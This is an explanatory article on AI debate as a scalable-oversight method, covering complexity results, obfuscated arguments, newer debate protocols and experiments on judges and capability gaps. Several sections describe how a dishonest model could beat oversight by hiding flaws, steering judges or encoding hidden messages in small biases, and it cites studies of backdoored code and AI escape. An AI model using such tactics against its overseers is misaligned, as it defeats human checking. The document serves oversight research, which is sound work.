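| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

Alice now has to say that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves of the range must add up to her wrong total, so at least one of them is always wrong. Each round halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one round.

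The same method works for any computer program that doesn't involve chance. Alice says what the program's memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half of the run in which he thinks she has made a mistake. In 30 rounds, they can narrow a run of a billion steps down to a single step.

### What a limited judge can decide

Computer scientists call a procedure polynomial if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. A judge working alone in polynomial time can decide only fairly easy questions. If one model can show the judge evidence, the judge can decide any question whose answer has a short proof. With a critic added and many rounds of replies between the two sides, the judge can decide a much wider range of questions.

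OpenAI proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limited number of moves. A computer could find out by trying every game and reusing the same memory each time, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. Two perfect players could settle it by playing one game from that position. The judge would only have to know the rules and count the score.

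The proof relies on a standard result, which is that every problem in PSPACE can take the form of such a game. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = yes.

Here H is the judge, the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. The formula means that Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second, and so on, until the judge says yes. If the answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to everything Alice might say.

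The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits the judge has to look at. Suppose that the judge's procedure for picking a winner is a circuit of m simple gates, each of which combines two bits. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which is log₂ m bits long, and then checks the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

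log₂ m + 3,

or 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

Debates can provably decide every problem in PSPACE even when the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, the judge would read about 20 bits, which is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge with a more complicated procedure would need to read more, but a procedure with a trillion gates would still require only 43 bits.

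### Winning moves that nobody can find

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, a debate over all numbers up to 200 bits long takes only 200 rounds, but the fastest counting method that OpenAI cites would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A machine that does a billion billion steps per second would need 40,000 years to finish. Without the exact counts, Bob can't tell which half of the range to pick.

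Suppose Alice and Bob both happen to know the right total for a huge range, but can only estimate the counts for smaller parts of it. Alice adds 1,000 to the total. She splits the range, estimates each half, and adjusts both estimates equally so they add up to her false total. Bob can't tell which half is further from the truth. Each time he guesses, he leaves about half of the remaining error behind, so after ten rounds the part they are still arguing about is off by only about one. If they need another hundred rounds to reach a number the judge can check, Alice's claim about that number will almost certainly be true.

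Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that, in general, a winning strategy may exist that no one can find. They also doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of problems like these. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, they argue, it has probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice. A dishonest debater can choose a case where what it learned doesn't hold.

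### How obfuscated arguments turned up in practice

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the puzzle argued before a judge who didn't, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

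At first, the dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions and using words with two meanings. The researchers then made debaters break their arguments into separate claims. They also let a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. This cross-examination makes it hard for a dishonest debater to change the meaning of a word halfway through.

They found no solution for cases where the honest debater can't find the mistake in a wrong argument. Barnes played both sides of one debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. As the dishonest debater, she could build an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

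An obfuscated argument is one known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could probably construct one for every physics question they were studying. Their tests were informal and don't show how often judges would fall for such arguments, but they do show that people can construct them without cryptography or advanced mathematics.

Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can tell the judge, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge accepts this objection, nobody can establish a complicated truth, but if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes such arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. A draw may be enough for a supplier if the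 company deploys code unless someone proves it unsafe.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic. In a simplified version, Alice wants to argue that the payment code is safe, which is false. She picks a digit of pi so far along that nobody can calculate it, and makes two claims:

1. Either the code is safe or the digit is even.
2. Either the code is safe or the digit is odd.

Together, these two claims would prove the code is safe, since no digit is both even and odd. Because the code is unsafe, exactly one claim is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. If Bob challenges either claim, Alice can split it in the same way using another digit. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one is false.

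No sensible judge would accept an argument about the digits of pi. The arguments in the physics debates were harder to dismiss because they made claims about physics, most of which were true.

### One chance in a million

Suppose Alice supports her claim about the payment code with 100 smaller claims, all of which have to be true. When Bob challenges one, she supports it with 100 more. When he challenges one of those, she supports it with another 100, any one of which the judge can check directly. If a claim is false, exactly one of the 100 claims supporting it is false, and Bob can't tell which.

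Bob has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false claim at each level, so he has a one in a million chance of picking it at all three. If he misses it once, everything below that point may be true, and the judge will see Alice successfully defend a true claim. Even if the company ran the debate a million times, Bob would have only a 63 percent chance of catching her at least once. The judge could check all million claims at the bottom with the same effort and be certain of finding the false one.

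Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove that if every claim is essential and there is no sturdier way to break up the argument, any method, whatever its rules, needs roughly a million queries to have a good chance of finding the flaw. Their proof assumes that the debaters and judge can find out what a person would think of a claim only by asking, so it would not apply to a debater that could use a pattern in human judgements to narrow the search.

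Lying takes little work by comparison. Alice writes only 300 claims in each debate, 100 at each of three levels. Adding a fourth level requires 100 more claims and reduces Bob's chance to one in 100 million.

### A number that both sides know is not prime

In the debate about the pipes, the honest side was only fairly sure that the argument was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, originally from Barnes, in which both sides can be almost certain that a flaw exists.

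Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring numbers that large can be very difficult, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that difficulty.

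Now suppose Alice says that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none contains a factor. One of these claims is false, because one range contains the smaller factor. Bob runs a primality test and knows that Alice is wrong, and so does Alice if she has run it too. But to pick the right range each time, Bob would need to know roughly where the factor is, and he has no practical way to find out. If Alice chooses ranges that are equally likely to contain it, he can only guess. Narrowing the search to a single number takes about 154 levels, so his chance of success is essentially zero.

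A judge who understood the test would believe Bob. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would defeat debate. The danger comes from cases where Bob is just as sure that Alice is wrong, but his reasons are as long and hard to check as her argument.

### What a stronger liar gains

OpenAI recognized in 2018 that if one debater, Alice, is too strong, she may tell lies that her opponent, Bob, can't refute. It suggested having the same model play both sides. This does not prevent obfuscated arguments, because Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw in her argument is. She only needs a problem that is too hard for Bob, even if it is also too hard for her.

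A stronger Alice has many more problems to choose from. Suppose Bob can check 10,000 claims before he has to choose, while Alice can check a million. She can then use an argument with a million claims, and even if she can find its flaw fairly easily, Bob has only a 1 percent chance of finding it. She can also test her arguments on a weaker model similar to Bob and keep only those whose flaws it misses. If the supplier's model wrote the payment code, it may have chosen where to put the flaw.

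With a hundred times as much computing power, Bob could check all million claims, but Alice could respond by adding another level of smaller claims. A weak liar can therefore beat a much stronger honest debater, as long as the liar can keep breaking claims into smaller ones and nothing about the claims reveals which one is false.

### Making the liar write everything down

Obfuscation depends on leaving most of the argument unwritten. Alice states 300 of the million claims, and the rest exist only as answers she would give if Bob asked. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes rules that prevent this.

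In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob checks the steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, whichever side it is on. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T.

The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. A false conclusion requires a false step somewhere in the text, and each step is small enough for Bob to check, so he no longer has to guess. In the prime number example, Alice would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is impossible. An honest debater could show that the number is not prime by writing a few thousand multiplications.

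Another version accounts for differences in human judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because she predicts that 75 percent of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the company asks a sample of people. Bob wins if their answers differ too much from Alice's prediction.

This version works well only if small errors don't add up to a large one. If every probability of a human saying yes changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε, for some modest K. The number of human judgements is fixed for a given K and grows with K². Even when K is 1, the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's prediction, and the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human ratings to settle one disputed step. A tighter proof might reduce this number considerably.

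Most of the extra work falls to the debaters. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the rule would require documentation of how and why every piece of the payment code works, detailed enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. In the earlier example, Alice would have to write a million claims instead of 300, and Bob would have to check them all. This might be acceptable for payment software, but it removes the main attraction of the 2018 game, that nobody had to spell out the whole argument. Later proposals, including prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity-based rules of Li and colleagues, are meant to keep arguments short without concealing flaws.

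Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the judge decides the disputed step correctly, apart from random variation. Persistent errors could do a lot of damage if the company uses the verdicts for training. In a mathematical model of training by debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which wrong answers outnumber wrong verdicts by as large a factor as they like.

Some knowledge can't be written out. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in something even when they can't give an argument a layperson could check step by step. A model that has read millions of programs might recognize that the payment code's design tends to fail, as an experienced engineer would. Under these rules, the model would lose to a rival that wrote out a wrong argument, unless it could point to the wrong step.

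## Debate rules that reduce what the honest side must compute

In the original debate game, Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to find the false claim in it. Two newer protocols drop this requirement and still let Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. In the first, Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the second, he picks claims at random, after checking that Alice's conclusion would still hold if a few of her claims were false. Both also limit an honest Alice, who can no longer rely on an argument that a single error would overturn.

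### Betting against the critic's estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob, the critic, is the estimator. A debate about whether the payment code is safe goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer makes a random draw from Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small prize if the draw matches her answer.
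2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. The computer uses them to draw a true-or-false answer for each one, and works out whether the current claim would follow. The result is 1 if it would and 0 if it wouldn't.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's probability for the current claim. If she said "too high", she earns his probability minus the result. Bob loses whatever she gains.
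5. Alice picks one sub-claim as the new current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the computer's result.

Suppose the code is unsafe, and Alice supports her claim that it is safe with 100 sub-claims. One of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the code is certainly unsafe and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with all 100 equally likely. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99 percent chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the first comparison.

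She now has to pick a sub-claim that Bob has misjudged. Leaving aside the size of the stakes, if she picks one at random and says that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she breaks even on average. She can't profit from her argument unless she can find the flaw herself.

### Why an honest prover still earns something

If Bob is the liar and says that safe code is certainly unsafe, Alice needs a way to penalize him. The protocol raises the stakes in every round by a factor ρ, which measures the stability of Alice's argument. If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion can be off by at most ρε.

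With ρ = 4 and three rounds of sub-claims, the opening prize is 1/256, the stakes in the three rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake on the judge's verdict is 1. Alice loses the opening prize because of Bob's lie, but she then says his estimate of zero is too low. If he gives honest probabilities for the sub-claims, the computer finds that the code is safe, and Alice earns 1/64.

To avoid this, Bob has to make the sub-claims look bad enough to support his lie. Since ρ is 4, he must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them. Alice picks that one, and a 25-point error at a stake of 1/16 also loses him 1/64. He can support that error with one of 6.25 points a level down, where the stake is 1/4, and support that in turn with one of about 1.6 points in front of the judge, where the stake is 1. He loses at least 1/64 wherever he stops, so he would have done better to be honest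 at the start and let Alice have her 1/256.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in general. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-question correctly, her expected reward is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of rounds. This holds against a critic of any size, so a dominant Bob can't talk down a true claim.

An unstable argument doesn't protect Alice in this way. If all 100 sub-claims in the earlier example were true and essential, Bob could still say that one of them was false, and he would be wrong by only one percentage point on each. If Alice's argument has the same form at every level, he is wrong by only one part in a million when the judge steps in, and Alice earns about a millionth. The company can't tell her from a liar with an obfuscated argument, so it has to reject both.

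The July 2026 correction changed what counts as a small error. Suppose 99 supporting claims are all true, and Bob says there is a 1 percent chance that they are all false together. His probability for each claim is off by one point. But he also implies that if the first claim is false, the second certainly is too, which is off by 100 points. The original definition used these conditional estimates, so it put no limit on how far Bob could shift the conclusion in such a case. The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability.

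The change weakened the result. The first version assumed arguments in which errors halve at each step up towards the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1, so errors at best stay the same size, and in most arguments they grow. This shrinks the guaranteed reward, which is about one four-millionth with ρ = 4 and ten rounds. Even if the guaranteed reward were 1/256, and Alice's reward typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, the company would need about 650 debates to reduce the uncertainty in her average reward to 1/256.

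### A critic who knows what the prover knows

The other half of the theorem covers a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward below

P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the company likes. Alice's argument doesn't have to be stable for this to hold, and nobody has to be able to answer her sub-questions. But Bob needs a circuit of size

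O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²).

Here q is the number of sub-claims in each step, n is the length of the question in bits, and the O leaves out a constant factor. Each gate in the circuit can use anything Alice can compute.

The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test that Alice could run distinguishes his estimates from the truth, averaged over many questions, the proof shifts his estimates to reduce the difference. Each shift is a step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. After a limited number of shifts, no such test is left, and Alice has no error to bet on. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every step requires the right answers. The proof shows that a good critic exists and isn't too large, but training still has to find him.

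Whether the formula's value is "not too large" depends heavily on q, the number of sub-claims per step. With five sub-claims per step, three rounds, ρ = 4 and η at 1 percent of the honest reward, the formula comes to about 10¹⁵ times n. With 99 sub-claims per step, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. The protocol is therefore feasible only when Alice breaks each claim into a few sub-claims.

When the models are unequal, the more serious condition is that Bob can use Alice's abilities. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result applies to debaters that are the same model or similar ones. If Alice is stronger, or just very different, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning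 or context.

The payment code example illustrates this failure. Suppose Alice knows which of the 100 sub-claims is false, while Bob again gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. She picks the false one and says his estimate is too high. If Bob then recognises the mistake, she earns 0.99/16, or about 0.06, which is sixteen times what honesty guarantees her. The rules reward her for knowing more than Bob, even though her answer about the code was wrong.

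The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that Alice is right about any single one, such as the question about the payment code. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy before Bob adapts to it. With ε at 1 percent, and again with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly in equilibrium, provided that she can supply stable arguments for all but about 0.004 percent of them.

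### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that makes Bob's job much easier. Three of them, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, had found and fixed the error in the earlier theorem.

Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her conclusion must follow from those answers by a rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is over an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d levels, the judge checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

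For example, the payment code might rely on an encryption library that has been through 99 published audits. The company agrees to treat the library as sound if a majority of the audits were both competent and favourable. Alice says 66 were. If the library fails this standard, at most 49 audits were both competent and favourable, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to read any audits. If he picks one of her claims at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false one.

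If Alice says that only 50 audits were competent and favourable, one false claim is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 50. Bob can reject this kind of argument.

Fractional block sensitivity puts a number on the difference. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then

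ρ = the smallest possible value of Σ tᵢ.

The best choice is to give each of the 66 audits a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With a very large number of audits and two thirds in favour, ρ is 4. The same ρ measures stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) explain in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that ρ also matches, up to a constant factor, an older measure of how hard it is to verify an answer by random checks.

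| Audits in favour, according to Alice (of 99) | False claims needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 audits on her side. Bob can find ρ for a majority vote with one division, but a complicated rule connecting 99 sub-claims could have up to 2⁹⁹ sets of mistakes to consider. The company would therefore want to agree on simple rules.

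### A catch rate that doesn't depend on the liar

If Alice's current claim is false, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be wrong. Correcting all of them would reverse her conclusion, so by definition the wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, or Bob would have rejected the argument. If he picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, he picks one she answered wrongly at least 1/ρ of the time.

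Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the judge is looking at a false claim with a probability of at least

ρ^(−d).

In this proof, Alice's chance of getting caught would be the same even if she had unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't know which claims are false and doesn't try to find out, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw well. If Alice is honest, she never loses, because every claim Bob could pick is true. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

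With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false answer loses at least one debate in 64 on average. One debate would be nearly worthless, but if the company runs 293, the chance of catching the lie is at least 99 percent. With 99 sub-claims under each claim, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level, and the judge looks at 293 of them.

The debaters do more work than that. Alice answers 297 sub-questions in each debate, or about 87,000 in all. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the debaters would have to go through all 970,299 claims.

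The number of debates grows quickly with the depth of the argument. Ten levels would take about 4,700 debates at ρ = 2 and about 4.8 million at ρ = 4, though even 4.8 million is very few compared with the 99¹⁰ claims at the bottom.

### How few questions could be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that gets the right answer with probability 1 − ε has to ask people at least

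(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

questions. For 99 percent reliability in the example, this is 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 293. The million queries needed for the earlier three-level argument with 100 essential claims at each step are another case of the same bound, with ρ = 100.

An argument with high sensitivity has many different sets of answers that, if changed, would reverse its conclusion. A checker that asks m questions can't cover them all, and there is always one set that it has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of asking about. If people's answers were different on exactly that set, the right conclusion would be the opposite one, and the checker would usually not notice, even if it could read the whole argument and an honest Bob were helping it.

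Classical results about interactive proofs avoid similar limits by using the internal workings of the computation they check, instead of only querying it. Li and colleagues think it implausible to do this with human judgement, since that would amount to reading the code that implements the judgement. They leave open whether a protocol could instead use the limits on Alice's computing power.

Bob does little more than roll dice, so a company may not need a second model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes it, arguing that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. In one version, a single model carries out the whole computation and commits to all the human answers it used by sending a short digital fingerprint of them. The company chooses which answers to check only after receiving the fingerprint. The model also gives a cryptographic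 proof that its conclusion follows from the answers.

This works when the conclusion would stay the same if a small share ε of the answers changed. A false conclusion then needs more than that share of false answers, so the company has to check only about 1/ε answers. If ε is 1 percent, 459 random checks will find a false answer with 99 percent probability. This version assumes that a cheating model has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have other versions that hold against unlimited computing power but take more work to check.

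Their method requires the company to specify the entire computation in advance and the model to complete all of it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can wait until Bob picks a claim before deciding how to break it up.

### Which true claims have stable arguments

Claims about safety are often fragile. Suppose the payment code is safe only if all 99 of its modules are safe. If Alice honestly argues that they all are, ρ is 99 because one mistake would reverse her conclusion, and Bob rejects the argument. If she instead argues that the code is unsafe because one particular module is, ρ is 1. Her conclusion changes only if she is wrong about that module, so Bob always picks it. The company can therefore confirm a danger with little work, but confirming safety takes far more.

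Debate can still catch lies when one step is fragile. If the company allows ρ = 99 at the top level and requires ρ = 4 at the two levels below, a debater who lies still loses at least one debate in 99 × 4 × 4 = 1,584. About 7,300 debates would catch the lie with 99 percent probability. If all three levels allowed ρ = 99, it would take about 4.5 million debates.

Asking more people the same questions doesn't help against a liar. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing a question, or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer, which is a good defence against human slips. But suppose Alice reports 99 people's answers about each of the 99 modules. To hide one unsafe module, she has to falsify only 50 of the 9,801 answers, and ρ rises from 99 to 196.

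Separate lines of evidence for the whole conclusion would help more. If a code review, a trial run and an outside attempt to break in all suggest that the code is safe, and the company goes by the majority, ρ is only 1.5. The majority rule has to give the right answer, though, and it won't if all three relied on the same faulty test data. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open problem whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

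Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes wrote in the same discussion that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 report. It has trouble with any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence, so some of those questions may have had stable arguments that nobody found.

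The honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question that comes up, so a weaker honest model may be unable to prove a true claim, even under rules that make false claims easy to refute.

### Small questions that the judge gets wrong

In both protocols, the judge eventually rules on one small claim, and both proofs assume the judge's answer is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate assumption from stability.

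Occasional mistakes by the judge are manageable, but they mean that a single loss no longer proves Alice lied. If the judge gets 1 percent of small questions wrong at random, an honest Alice will lose about three of her 293 debates and has only a 5 percent chance of winning them all. The company could reduce these errors by putting each final claim to several people and using the majority answer. Errors that people share are harder to remove, because the majority will be wrong too.

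A persuasive Alice can create such errors. If she can get the judge to accept nine out of ten of her false claims, her chance of losing a debate may fall from 1 in 64 to 1 in 640, and the company would need about 2,900 debates instead of 293. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that she can't tell in advance which claims the judge will believe. Alice decides how to break up the argument, and if she can put every falsehood where the judge is sure to accept it, she will win however many debates the company runs. The theorem's protection against unlimited computing power therefore doesn't extend to unlimited persuasive skill.

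A skilled debater can also influence the judge without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many sets of true claims may support the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose the set that serves some other purpose. The supplier's model might win an honest debate about its own code by using examples that make a competitor's product look dangerous.

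Holland and colleagues analyse one way a debater can hide a message in doubly-efficient debate. Alice's predictions of human judgements have to be accurate only to within a small tolerance, so she can bias each one slightly and still win. These biases can carry information about a matter the debate was not meant to address. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, so a long debate can convey a lot through biases too small to dispute. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This takes the judge more work and makes that strategy harder to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcript carries no other hidden message.

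## Measured results when debaters, critics and judges differ in ability

Debaters can differ in ability from each other, as when the supplier's model faces a weaker critic, or from the judge, as when an engineer has to decide which of them is right. People often call both differences a capability gap, but most experiments measure only the gap between debaters and judge, because both debaters are copies of the same model. Good results from those experiments are therefore weak evidence about a debate between the supplier's model and a weaker critic.

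### Judges who couldn't read the text

The early successes came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a story and the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent of the time after consultancy, in which one person argues for an answer unopposed. When AI models did the arguing, the figures were 78 percent for debate and 80 percent for consultancy, so debate had no advantage.

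Stronger models did better a few months later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about science fiction stories. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the accurate ones. The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
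|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one that a model without access to the story rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Extra skill helped both sides of a debate, but it helped the side arguing for the correct answer more. A consultant assigned the wrong answer had no equally skilled opponent to argue against it.

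Much of the benefit of debate came from the quotations. Without them, model judges were less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. Debate did not help when the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters. Claude 2 answered general knowledge questions no better after reading a debate between two copies of GPT-4 than it did alone.

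Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more thoroughly, using nine sets of questions and four judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate helped every judge except the weakest when they couldn't see the source text, but all four did even better when they could read it.

On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate as a judge, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debate may therefore help most when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly, mainly on questions with hidden text.

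Results were more encouraging in debates where one model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. It was right on 84 percent of the questions without hidden text or images. When it was wrong, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it than if it argued unopposed, as a consultant. With an opponent, judges were also somewhat more likely to reject a right answer. For a company deciding whether to deploy payment code, catching more errors is usually worth the extra false rejections.

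### Turning a gap in ability into a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between overseer and overseen with Elo ratings, a system originally developed for chess. If an overseer has a rating of E_G in some game and the model it oversees has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

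Suppose a reviewer of the payment code has a rating of 1,000 at finding planted flaws, and the supplier's model has a rating of 1,200 at hiding them. The reviewer's expected success rate is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 24 percent. If the gap were 400 points, the rate would fall to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability separately from their ratings in each game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They estimated how much an extra point of general ability adds to a model's rating in each game. They theorize that a model plays very badly below some level of general ability, that its rating rises in a straight line above that level, and that it eventually plays so well that further ability adds nothing. Programs that language models wrote to play a simple counting game fitted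 this pattern.

They tested four games that resemble oversight. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find a hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
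| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A success rate of 51.7 percent makes debate look about four times as safe as the next best game, but with a judge this far behind, it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin picks the right debater half the time. In the other games, random play almost never works. By the Elo formula, a judge with a lead of only 12 points would also succeed 51.7 percent of the time.

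Engels and colleagues tested debates in which the judge and the debaters differed in ability. More capable debaters were no better at making the judge choose wrongly. The researchers expected this because the debaters work against each other. More capable judges chose correctly more often on three of the four sets of questions. The experiment therefore supports improving the judge, but it provides no evidence about debates between a strong debater and a weak one.

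The percentages in the table also assume that the company can use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to the game rating. Against a model 400 points more capable, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of success in one step. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 76 percent chance at each, or 58 percent overall. But if the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent.

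The backdoor game is the closest to checking payment code. A model had to change a short program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input, and then get it past a reviewer. More capable models won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The reviewer was just as likely to catch a working backdoor from a strong model as from a weak one. This is reassuring, but the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The models of late 2026 are far better at programming, and a payment system has many more places to hide a flaw than a short program does.

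### When a critic helps a weaker judge

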